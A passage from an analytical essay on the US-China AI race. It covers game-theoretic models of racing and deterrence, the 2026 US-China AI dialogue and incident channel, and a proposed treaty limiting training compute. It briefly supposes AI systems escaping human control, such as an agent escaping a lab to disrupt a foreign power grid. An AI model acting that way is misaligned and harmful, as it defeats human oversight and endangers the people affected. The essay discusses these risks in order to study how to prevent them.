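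Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that much safety research helps only if developers can stop. A test that reveals a dangerous ability is of little use to a team that will release the system anyway. If AI improves twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation. Preventing other dangers, such as misuse or a war started to stop a rival from succeeding, requires laws and political agreements that better AI cannot produce by itself.

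They also doubt that the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive advantage, because it might need to be many generations ahead and a rival could catch up by stealing the model. Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence.

Some of these replies are weaker when combined. If a decisive advantage is unlikely, countries have less reason to race, but rivals also have less reason to attack the leader, and a coup by the people who control the AI becomes less likely. The danger of losing control of the AI remains even if no country could dominate the others.

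In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that Aschenbrenner's plan doesn't explain how the United States would reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, or how it would then make China accept its safety rules. He also assumes that an American government with a lead would use it to work on safety. President Trump wrote in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Rendall and colleagues think his administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

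They also doubt that the two governments are racing to superintelligence yet. China's public statements and actions don't clearly suggest that it is, and the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on exports of advanced chips. If the governments aren't racing, declaring a race could start one, because China might conclude that it had to compete. But public behaviour is weak evidence about secret plans, and companies can race even when governments don't.

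### Threatening to sabotage a rival

A state could also try to deter its rivals from seeking dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls its version of this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It argues that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival kept control of it. States would therefore disable any project that came too close to building it, first through covert sabotage, then through open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by attacking data centres. If every state expected this, none would gain by seeking dominance.

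High enmity encourages a race, but it also makes this threat more believable. A state that considers a rival's success as bad as extinction has good reason to risk a crisis to prevent it. But both sides have to share that view and know that they do. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless, though they think this could change if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very rapidly.

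The threat may also be unstable. A state that retaliates after a nuclear attack knows the attack has happened, whereas under MAIM it would have to strike before the superintelligence existed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that companies may learn to defend their data centres against sabotage and cyberattacks, leaving missiles as the only threat. A government that mistakenly believed its rival was training a superintelligence might then launch missiles and start a nuclear war. States under this pressure might also train AI to outmanoeuvre powerful opponents, which could make the AI harder to control.

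Even successful deterrence might not last. As algorithms and chips improve, developers may need smaller facilities, which would be harder for rivals to find and destroy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that deterrence could allow time for safety research and diplomacy, but they do not know whether it would make nuclear war more or less likely than a race would. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead suggests that the United States prepare to withstand whatever advanced AI brings, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

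### Is the race a Prisoner's Dilemma?

People who consider restraint hopeless often argue that "if we don't build it, then they will". *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an online essay, disputes this argument and points out that it treats the race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, defends that description. He lists five conditions for such a tragedy: several independent actors, choices that harm others, a private gain from defecting whatever the others do, a shared loss when everyone defects, and weak enforcement. He argues that AI meets all five and is harder to control than nuclear weapons, partly because more actors can enter the field. His main evidence is the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international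 talks on such weapons.

The drone war shows how quickly enemies adopt a useful weapon, but superintelligence, unlike drones, might disempower the side that deploys it. Dasdan's third condition is therefore the one in dispute. If a state expects a reckless project to destroy it, it may gain nothing by racing against a rival that holds back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a Prisoner's Dilemma and then change its payoffs to reflect their arguments.

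| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding deterrence and cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They say racing is no longer the dominant strategy in the third row. Yet it is still never worse than holding back, so a cautious state would race. Both choices yield 3 if the rival holds back, while racing yields 1 and holding back yields 0 if the rival races. Only the last row is an Assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma, because it includes the benefits of cooperation. Their argument is best read as an account of what cooperation would have to offer.

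Katzke and Futerman also describe the race as a trust dilemma. In their example, each state's payoff is 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. A state should then hold back if it sees more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too, so even inspections that are far from perfect could be enough. But that threshold depends on how bad it is to be left behind. If being left behind were worth −10 instead of 0, the state would need to be at least 58 per cent sure that its rival would hold back.

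### When fear of disaster is enough

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows how the same race can become different games. Each of two states chooses either to race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or to pause and make the technology completely safe. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so W, the winner's advantage, stands in for enmity. C is the harm from a catastrophe. The table applies the paper's formulas to two equally capable states when luck has little effect on who wins.

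| Winner's advantage (W) | Race whatever the rival does | Do what the rival does | Pause whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| 0.5 | C below 0.3 | C from 0.3 to 3.9 | C above 3.9 |
| 0.2 | Never | C below 1.0 | C above 1.0 |

The first column of results is a Prisoner's Dilemma and the second is an Assurance game. In the third, both states fear catastrophe enough to stop without a treaty. If a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good, two states with a W of 1 need to trust each other to pause, but with a W of 0.2 each would pause on its own.

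Unequal states can face a fourth situation, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. Suppose W is 1, C is 2 and the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice. The leader will pause even if its rival races, because it would still win 62 per cent of the time. The weaker state will race even if the leader pauses, because racing is its best chance of catching up. Building trust would not solve the problem, because the weaker state would race even if it were sure the leader had paused.

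Roussel and colleagues use the model to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in a state's own interest. But their formulas assume that a pause still ends with one state winning, and with no risk of catastrophe. That is closer to a slow, perfectly safe race than to a ban. If safety research might fail, this assumption makes pausing look more attractive than it is. It also leaves out people who want a future without superintelligence.

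If a lasting ban replaces the safe race, the resulting game may be neither a Prisoner's Dilemma nor an Assurance game. Suppose W is 0.5 and C is 1. If both states race, each has an expected payoff of about 0.49. If each values a world without superintelligence at only 0.4, perhaps because it counts the people superintelligence might have saved by finding a cure, both would rather race than accept a ban. Neither government would see a problem, but citizens who rated extinction as much worse than their governments did would.

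In more recent models, the answer also depends on beliefs. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) includes what AI earns before AGI arrives, how much harm states think the dangers would cause, and how soon they expect AGI. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that cooperation could become possible when the model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

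Roussel and colleagues think states increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. This fear may mean that some governments are no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but a government cannot directly observe its rival's enmity or estimate of the danger, so distrust could still lead both to race.

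## What have governments managed to agree on about AI?

Talking can reduce this kind of distrust, and in 2026 the United States and China resumed talks on AI after a break of about two years. By early December they had agreed to hold regular talks and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither had promised to slow down AI development. An American official also said that their presidents had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions.

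### From Geneva to Shenzhen

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their experts should discuss the dangers of advanced AI. The two sides met in Geneva in May 2024 and compared their approaches to safety, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024). In November 2024, the presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this point in their written accounts, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. But direct engagement on AI safety had stopped after the Geneva meeting, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

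President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 ended the freeze. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two countries would look for ways to keep AI models out of the hands of "nonstate actors", such as criminals and terrorists, Semafor reported. In September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security.

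At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, the U.S. and Chinese governments published nearly identical sentences about AI, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes in full. They said they had set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, would hold the next exchange in November, and would open a channel for incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) adds that the two militaries agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

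The US and Chinese texts differ mainly in their name for the technology. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text uses "AI Dialogue", and China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

In a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. The next day, Bessent told CNBC about the agreement on military decisions, and Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". This was a change for Trump, who had said in September that he was reluctant to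 add guardrails. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

VOA reports that no written statement released after the Shenzhen talks included the military agreement. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called more generally for both countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. By early December, neither the terms of the guardrails nor any account of the dialogue round due in November appeared to have been made public. The two presidents expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

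### What an incident channel can do

Neither government has said what counts as an incident, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) and other reports point out. They also haven't said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that an AI agent breaking into computer systems in the other country might trigger a warning. He also points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold.

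The channel resembles the direct line that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American laboratory and disrupts a Chinese power grid. Suppose also that China is sure to trace the agent, and that there is a 20 per cent chance it will mistake the accident for an attack and retaliate, doing the United States 50 units of harm. Staying silent would then do the United States 10 units of harm on average. If a prompt warning would prevent the mistake and do only 4 units of harm through embarrassment and revealed secrets, the United States should give it.

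But if China had only a one-in-four chance of tracing the agent, the expected loss from silence would be 2.5, and the United States would be better off saying nothing. The channel is therefore most useful for accidents that the other side would notice anyway. It gives a government little reason to report a near miss in its own laboratories, even though the other country's researchers might learn more from it than from a visible accident.

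### How much human control?

Bessent described the military agreement in two ways in the same interview. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that "no major military operation" should begin without a human involved. A ship that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would break the first rule but probably not the second. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

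Human involvement can also mean very little. An officer with five seconds to approve a computer's choice of target is involved, but may not be making the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He also said that China's military wants AI precisely to act faster than its adversaries.

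The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was narrower and clearer. But Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at a leading Chinese university, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, and wants the United States and China to identify red lines instead. Neither country has been keen to accept detailed rules alongside other countries. At a conference on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a set of principles, but the United States and China both declined.

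### What the two governments left out

The US and Chinese governments have said nothing jointly about slowing AI development. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China's foreign ministry had dismissed calls from American technology leaders to pace development as "fear-mongering". If both governments meant what they said, they agree that development should not slow down.

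They also avoided the question of who should have the most computing power. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said export controls were not on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI in New York (The Business Times, *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*). On 16 November the United States announced new controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that the rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and that China threatened countermeasures.

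Some analysts would link chip controls to safety talks. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the United States should consider loosening its chip controls in exchange for a safety agreement. Such compensation could make agreement possible in the rival-futures game. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* contrasts his view with Anthropic's, which combines tighter controls with safety talks. Triolo objects that publicly accusing China of relying on theft and loopholes will make those talks harder. The difficulty with Mallaby's trade is that China would still have the chips if its safety promise lapsed.

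Exchanging test methods looks easier, but it is unclear who would do it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both countries, the people who know how to evaluate advanced models and the people with the authority to act on the results are often different people. At least nine American agencies and offices are involved, and none is clearly in charge.

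### Summits and the United Nations

Broader agreements have contained weaker commitments. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It committed them to cooperate in understanding the risks but set no limits.

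At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, endorsed a closing statement that focused more on access and sustainability than on catastrophe. The United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government, by contrast, wanted more practical detail on global governance and more attention to national security.

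Both countries endorsed the declaration from the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, as did China and more than 80 others. It encouraged countries to spread AI's benefits more widely, but all its initiatives were voluntary. At the same summit, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI. He repeated the point after the September agreement with China, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

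The United Nations General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who summarise research on AI without recommending policies. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss AI once a year. Neither deals with military AI. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate said the panel exceeded the United Nations' mandate.

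In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai, to help countries share the technology and coordinate their rules. Days earlier, the Trump administration had published a plan that called for countering Chinese influence in international bodies, so American membership was unlikely. The United States seems to prefer no world body for AI to one in which China or a majority of the United Nations could outvote it. China has less to fear from such a body, since many developing countries share its wish for easier access to AI.

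### The commitments by subject

The next table lists the most specific commitment on each subject that includes both the United States and China.

| Subject | Commitment | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Open a channel for AI incidents | Written, but without terms |
| Military use | Human control of nuclear decisions (2024) | Written, non-binding |
| Military use | Human involvement in major operations (2026) | Spoken, reported by one side |
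| Testing | Exchange methods for testing models | An American official's expectation |
| Speed | None | None |
| Distribution of power | Spread access to AI (New Delhi) | Voluntary |
| End state | AI should be safe and benefit people | General aims in summit declarations |

None of these commitments is legally binding. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, does bind the countries that ratify it, but China has not signed it. The convention protects human rights and democracy, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

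In the table, the United States and China are most specific about accidents and nuclear decisions, where a mistake could hurt both, and promise almost nothing about power. This may be because rivals agree most readily on what they both fear, or because the things they agreed on required little of them or were easy to check.

Ease of verification does little to explain this agreement. The American and Chinese presidents reportedly agreed on human involvement even though an American inspector could not tell from outside whether a Chinese officer or a computer program had chosen a target. Verification mattered more for the 1963 test ban, because an undetected test could have given one side an advantage. The two sides give up so little by making a loosely worded promise about human involvement that neither has much reason to check whether the other keeps it.

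A better rival explanation is that the governments agreed to these commitments because none of them demands much. To separate this explanation from fear, we need a danger that both governments want to avoid but that would be burdensome to prevent. Misuse by terrorists and criminals is a good candidate. Tsinghua CISS calls it perhaps the most promising area for cooperation, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that neither government can contain the worst cases alone. It was also the purpose Bessent gave for the talks in May. But keeping powerful models from terrorists and criminals would mean restricting who can download them, which would burden the many Chinese developers that release their models freely. Seven months after the talks, the governments had announced no commitment on misuse.

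At the September summit, the two countries also agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of each other's goods, choosing goods that neither considered sensitive. They had still not settled the details in November. This agreement required only small concessions and had little to do with fear. Fear therefore does not seem necessary for an agreement, and it has not been enough to produce one that requires large concessions. It may still help determine which small concessions governments bother to make.

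This is a small sample, and the negotiators chose what went into it. Greer's remark about export controls shows the two sides kept at least one dispute over power out of the AI talks. Fearon's warning about biased samples of arms and trade talks applies here too. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the present relationship allows.

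### A proposal to halt progress towards superintelligence

Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, have drafted a much more demanding agreement, published in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would stop progress towards superintelligence until developers could continue safely. People could keep using existing AI.

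The main limit is on training, in which a model learns from data. Developers measure training by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. The draft prohibits training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or training an existing model with more than 10²³ additional operations. Developers would have to declare training above 10²² operations and let inspectors monitor it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, which is about 20 times the limit.

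Inspectors would enforce the limit by tracking chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, among the most advanced in 2023, would have to keep them in a registered and monitored facility. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them running at half that speed would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a group that stayed just below the registration limit could not break the training limit quickly. But it could secretly pass the 10²² threshold for declaring its work in about two weeks.

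Limits on computing power weaken as researchers find more efficient methods. A 2024 study by Epoch AI estimated that the computing power language models need to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need only 10²⁴ in a little over two years. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to prohibit research that would make training more efficient or the agreement harder to verify. This ban is probably the hardest part to enforce, because a new method can be written down in a notebook. Governments would look for violations by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence.

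Countries that discovered a violation could impose sanctions and, in the worst case, disable the facility. They could also act against countries that had never joined. The threat resembles the one behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, but published limits and inspectors should make it less likely that one country would attack another by mistake.

Scher and colleagues think these measures are justified because superintelligence could escape human control and kill everyone, and because a race towards it could start a war. Their plan relies on verification because they assume the leading powers will not trust each other. Chips are convenient to verify, since few companies can make the best ones and large numbers of them need a lot of electricity. They judged the plan technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that new methods could undermine it and that governments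 did not yet have the political will. The exemption for existing AI becomes more dangerous with each year of delay, because it would cover every stronger model released in the meantime.

Most critics of pauses and computing limits were not responding to this draft, but several of their objections apply to it. Amodei objected that authoritarian states would ignore a pause. The draft partly addresses this, since it would bind China and threaten anyone who carried on, but it works only if China agrees. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computing power and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Scher and colleagues share some of that concern, which is why they would restrict research as well. But restricting research strengthens the objection that a coalition able to inspect laboratories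 and forbid lines of research would have a great deal of power. Narayanan and Kapoor warned about that danger, and Kratsios rejects any "globalist scheme of control".

### Does a halt take a side?

The draft partly avoids the dispute over end states because, like the 2025 statement that Steve Bannon and Susan Rice both signed, it leaves open what people should do with superintelligence if they ever learn to build it safely. An American who wants democracies to lead and a Chinese official who wants equal rights to develop AI could both accept a halt without changing their minds.

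But a halt is also an outcome, and it is the one some people want least, including patients waiting for a cure and opponents of central control such as Richard Sutton. The United States and China would stop together, which removes one fault of the Baruch Plan, but they would stop from different positions and then supervise everyone else. A country with few chips and no leading laboratory might see this as little different from a permanent division like the one between nuclear powers and other states.

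Somebody would also have to decide when superintelligence was no longer premature. Suppose the United States would accept a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe from building it, and China only 1 per cent. If both had a veto, China could prolong the halt for years after the United States was willing to proceed, and American officials might suspect it of using safety as an excuse to catch up. Without vetoes, each country would have to accept in advance that others might start building a future it rejected.

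## How can rivals cooperate without settling what future they want?

A halt to AI development could leave governments as divided over superintelligence as they were before the halt. Yet people who disagree about ultimate aims still share courts, cities and markets. Sometimes they agree on a rule for different reasons, or strike a bargain that each side likes by its own standards. They can also postpone the choice that divides them. Rivals over AI could try any of these approaches, but each requires conditions that rivals often lack.

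### Agreeing on a rule for different reasons

Judges on the same court often disagree about what justice is, but they still have to decide cases. The legal scholar Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, argued that they do this through "incompletely theorized agreements", in which they settle who wins and give a narrow reason without agreeing on a deeper theory. Lawmakers can also agree on a law without persuading each other of their reasons for it. One may vote to protect endangered species because she thinks people have duties to nature, and another because a rare plant might contain a medicine.

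Sunstein's best example is the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing federal crimes. Some people urged them to base punishments on what offenders deserved, but the members disagreed about which crimes were more serious. Others urged them to choose the sentences that would best deter crime, but nobody had evidence linking small changes in sentences to changes in crime. The commission instead started from the average sentences judges had given in the past and departed from them only for specific reasons. Sunstein admits that those past sentences may have reflected ignorance or prejudice, which the members' agreement did not remove.

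People can also agree on a principle and leave its application open, as when they accept that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. Sunstein notes that this has helped countries adopt constitutions, but it leaves the dispute to whoever has to apply the words. The United Nations declaration on cloning does this with the words "inasmuch as", as do summit declarations that AI should be safe and benefit everyone. An agreement to report certain AI accidents within 24 hours would be closer to the commission's guidelines. Governments could accept it for different reasons and still know whether someone had broken it.

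Sunstein thought narrow agreements also make defeat easier to accept, because the losers "lose a decision, but not the world". Their deeper beliefs remain respectable and may prevail in a later case. But if one decision permanently settled who would control superintelligence, those beliefs might never get another chance to prevail. Narrow agreements are therefore better suited to the many smaller decisions that come first.

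Agreements also last longer when the parties believe in them. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) imagined three groups of citizens who support the same basic liberties. The first group's religion teaches toleration, and the second has a liberal philosophy that values individual freedom. The third has no wider doctrine but thinks these liberties normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus because each group supports the arrangement on its own moral grounds. He contrasted it with a modus vivendi, such as a treaty that two hostile states obey only because neither would gain by breaking it.

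Rawls distinguished a modus vivendi from a consensus by asking whether each group would still support the arrangement if it became dominant. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. Where they tolerated each other, they had only a modus vivendi, because either side would have ended toleration once it was strong enough. Rawls thought such a truce could grow into a consensus as people came to value what they had first accepted reluctantly. That took generations in Europe, and AI's developers may not allow that much time.

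Rawls was writing about citizens who share a democratic tradition, which the American and Chinese governments do not. His question is still useful for them, because some agreements could survive a change in power without any shared morality. A country that became much stronger than its rivals would still not want a computer to launch its nuclear missiles by mistake, so it would have its own reason to keep people in charge of them. It would have much less reason to keep a promise to hold back its AI research.

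In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied Sunstein's idea to a quarrel among AI policy researchers. Some worried mainly about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and others about the dangers of much more capable systems. Stix and Maas argued that the two groups could support many of the same policies. For example, both might want researchers to be careful about publishing work that others could misuse, one group because of criminals and disinformation and the other because of what more advanced systems might make possible. They also suggested cooperating on military AI, the integrity of public debate, and protecting people from surveillance and manipulation.

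Stix and Maas found an encouraging precedent in the scientists who campaigned against missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s. The campaigners agreed closely on concrete policies and built links with Soviet scientists, which Stix and Maas believe helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

Stix and Maas also describe three ways such an agreement can go wrong. It may break down suddenly when AI changes, because the parties never worked out the limits of their agreement. If they settle on a policy too early, they may cut short a discussion that would have led both to prefer a better one. Or they may agree only on something vague, such as "responsible AI development", when they needed a certification scheme with named safety tests. That would leave them without a useful policy or an open argument about their differences.

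The researchers had an easier problem than rival governments do. Both groups of researchers wanted AI to benefit society, and neither would have been in danger if the other's policies had succeeded. A government, however, may oppose a sensible rule because it would help a rival.

### Trading across moral differences

When rivals cannot find a rule they all support, they may still be able to trade. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes exchanges that are possible because people have different moral views. In one example, Victoria cares most about animal suffering and Paul about global poverty. Paul agrees to become a vegetarian, and in return Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice, and both think the world is better as a result.

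Even people on opposite sides of an issue can trade. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give the same amount to a campaign for gun control. If the campaigns are equally effective, the donations cancel out, so both would rather give the money to Oxfam, a charity they both support.

The trade can work even if each donor is too optimistic about their own side. Suppose each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other's. Rebecca then believes the two donations together would do as much for gun rights as an unopposed $500. She should agree to the trade if she thinks $2,000 for Oxfam would do more good than that $500, which means she thinks a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as an unopposed dollar for her campaign.

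Arms races and the geoengineering clashes in the laboratory waste effort in a similar way, so governments might make similar trades. But Ord says moral trade requires two kinds of trust. Victoria has to trust that Paul has stopped eating meat, which she can check now and then. She also has to trust that he would not have stopped anyway, which is much harder to check, and even Paul may not know. A government that offered to cancel an AI project in return for a concession would raise the same doubt, because it might have been about to cancel the project anyway for lack of money.

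In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse extend the idea to the whole future. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar kind of society, while a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible anywhere in the universe. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies that people could reach. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted, because they want different things from space. Other groups might trade because they differ in patience or willingness to take risks.

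Groups can also share resources if the same resources can give both what they want. People who value only bliss and people who value wisdom might create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. However, MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that similar values can make trade harder. Two groups that each want to fill the world with worship of their own god have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

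Rivals also have less to gain from trade if each extra galaxy is worth as much to them as the last. A group like that never has enough, so it has nothing it can give up cheaply. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect more people to think this way as they become richer, because they will already have satisfied their more limited wants. MacAskill nevertheless considers compromise the likeliest way to a nearly ideal future, in Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*

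### The price of accepting a rival's future

The rival-futures game shows what a trade between governments would have to achieve. State A's rules are worth 2 to A and −1 to B, and no agreement is worth 0 to each. If A gives B something worth t in exchange for adopting A's rules, A gets 2 − t and B gets t − 1.

| Transfer from A to B (t) | A's payoff | B's payoff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | B refuses |
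| 1 | 1 | 0 | B is indifferent |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Both gain |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | A is indifferent |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | A refuses |

Any transfer between 1 and 2 leaves neither state worse off than having no agreement. But A wants to pay close to 1 and B wants to receive close to 2, so they could still spend years bargaining over the amount, as in Fearon's waiting contest.

The table assumes that whatever A gives up is worth the same amount to B. If they value it differently, a trade can be much better. For example, if A gives up something worth 0.5 to itself but 1.5 to B, both can gain with little loss to A. But if B gets less than half a point of value from each point A gives up, A would have to give up more than 2 points to compensate B, and no deal is possible.

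Compensation can do almost nothing to overcome some objections. A government that believed research cloning killed human beings could hardly accept it in return for lower tariffs. Someone who thinks that people must never hand control to machines may refuse to do so whatever they were offered. These parties might still trade over other issues, but not over the one that divides them most.

Rivals could divide the world so that each keeps its own rules, instead of one side paying the other to accept its rules. This works less well the more easily a technology crosses borders. Suppose A and B each run their own region, and each values this at 1. If A's rules allow its companies to release AI agents that spread across the internet and do 1.5 points of damage in B's region, B's payoff falls to −0.5. B will then reject the division unless A restrains those companies or pays B at least half a point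 in compensation.

People may also care about what happens on the other side. A democracy might refuse to leave a billion people under a permanent dictatorship, even if the dictator never threatened anyone else. If digital minds can suffer, a person who cares about them will object to their mistreatment in any galaxy. Division works best when each side objects to living under the other's rules but can tolerate other people doing so.

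### When bargaining rewards threats

Anyone who pays to prevent something gives others a reason to threaten it. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Even if he pays and she harms none of them, Bob will probably think the world would have been better without her.

Alice may sometimes have to carry out a threat to make the next one believable, and the resulting harm could outweigh the gains from trade. Suppose 95 per cent of the world's resources go to things Bob thinks are good and 5 per cent go to carrying out threats. If a unit spent on deliberate harm is 19 times as bad as an ordinary unit is good, the harm cancels all the good. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore think it is worth trying hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires considerable sacrifices.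 They are not sure that groups with different values would accept a legal system able to prevent them, or that the system would last.

Threats are harder to recognise when a party threatens to do something it might have wanted to do anyway. If a country announces a dangerous AI project and asks for compensation to stop, its rivals may not know whether the project is a threat or a real plan. They may miss a worthwhile trade by refusing to pay, but paying may lead other countries to announce projects of their own. Ord's problem of knowing what someone would have done otherwise therefore affects blackmail as well as honest trade.

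### Promises the winner can break

Even an acceptable price is useless if B does not expect to receive it. A might promise yearly payments, become much stronger under its own rules, and then stop paying. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) showed that such commitment problems can cause wars even when both states know that some settlement would leave them better off.

Suppose two states, A and B, divide 100 units of benefit a year for four years. B has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war today, but A's progress in AI will reduce this to 20 per cent from next year. The winner would take everything for the remaining years, but the war would destroy 20 units a year. Fighting now is therefore worth an expected 224 units to B (0.7 × 80 × 4).

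A could promise B 60 units a year, or 240 in total. A would keep 160, far more than the 96 it could expect from a war. Both should prefer this deal to war, but B cannot rely on A to keep it. From the second year, fighting would be worth only 0.2 × 80, or 16 units a year, to B, so A could cut its payments to 16 without provoking a war. Even if A handed over all 100 units in the first year, B would get only 148 in total. That is less than B could expect from fighting immediately, so it attacks in the first year.

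The danger comes from how quickly power shifts. Suppose B's chance of winning fell more gradually, to 55 per cent in the second year, 35 per cent in the third and 20 per cent in the fourth.

| Year | B's chance of winning | What fighting would be worth to B | Payment that keeps the peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 224 | 92 |
| 2 | 55% | 132 | 76 |
| 3 | 35% | 56 | 40 |
| 4 | 20% | 16 | 16 |

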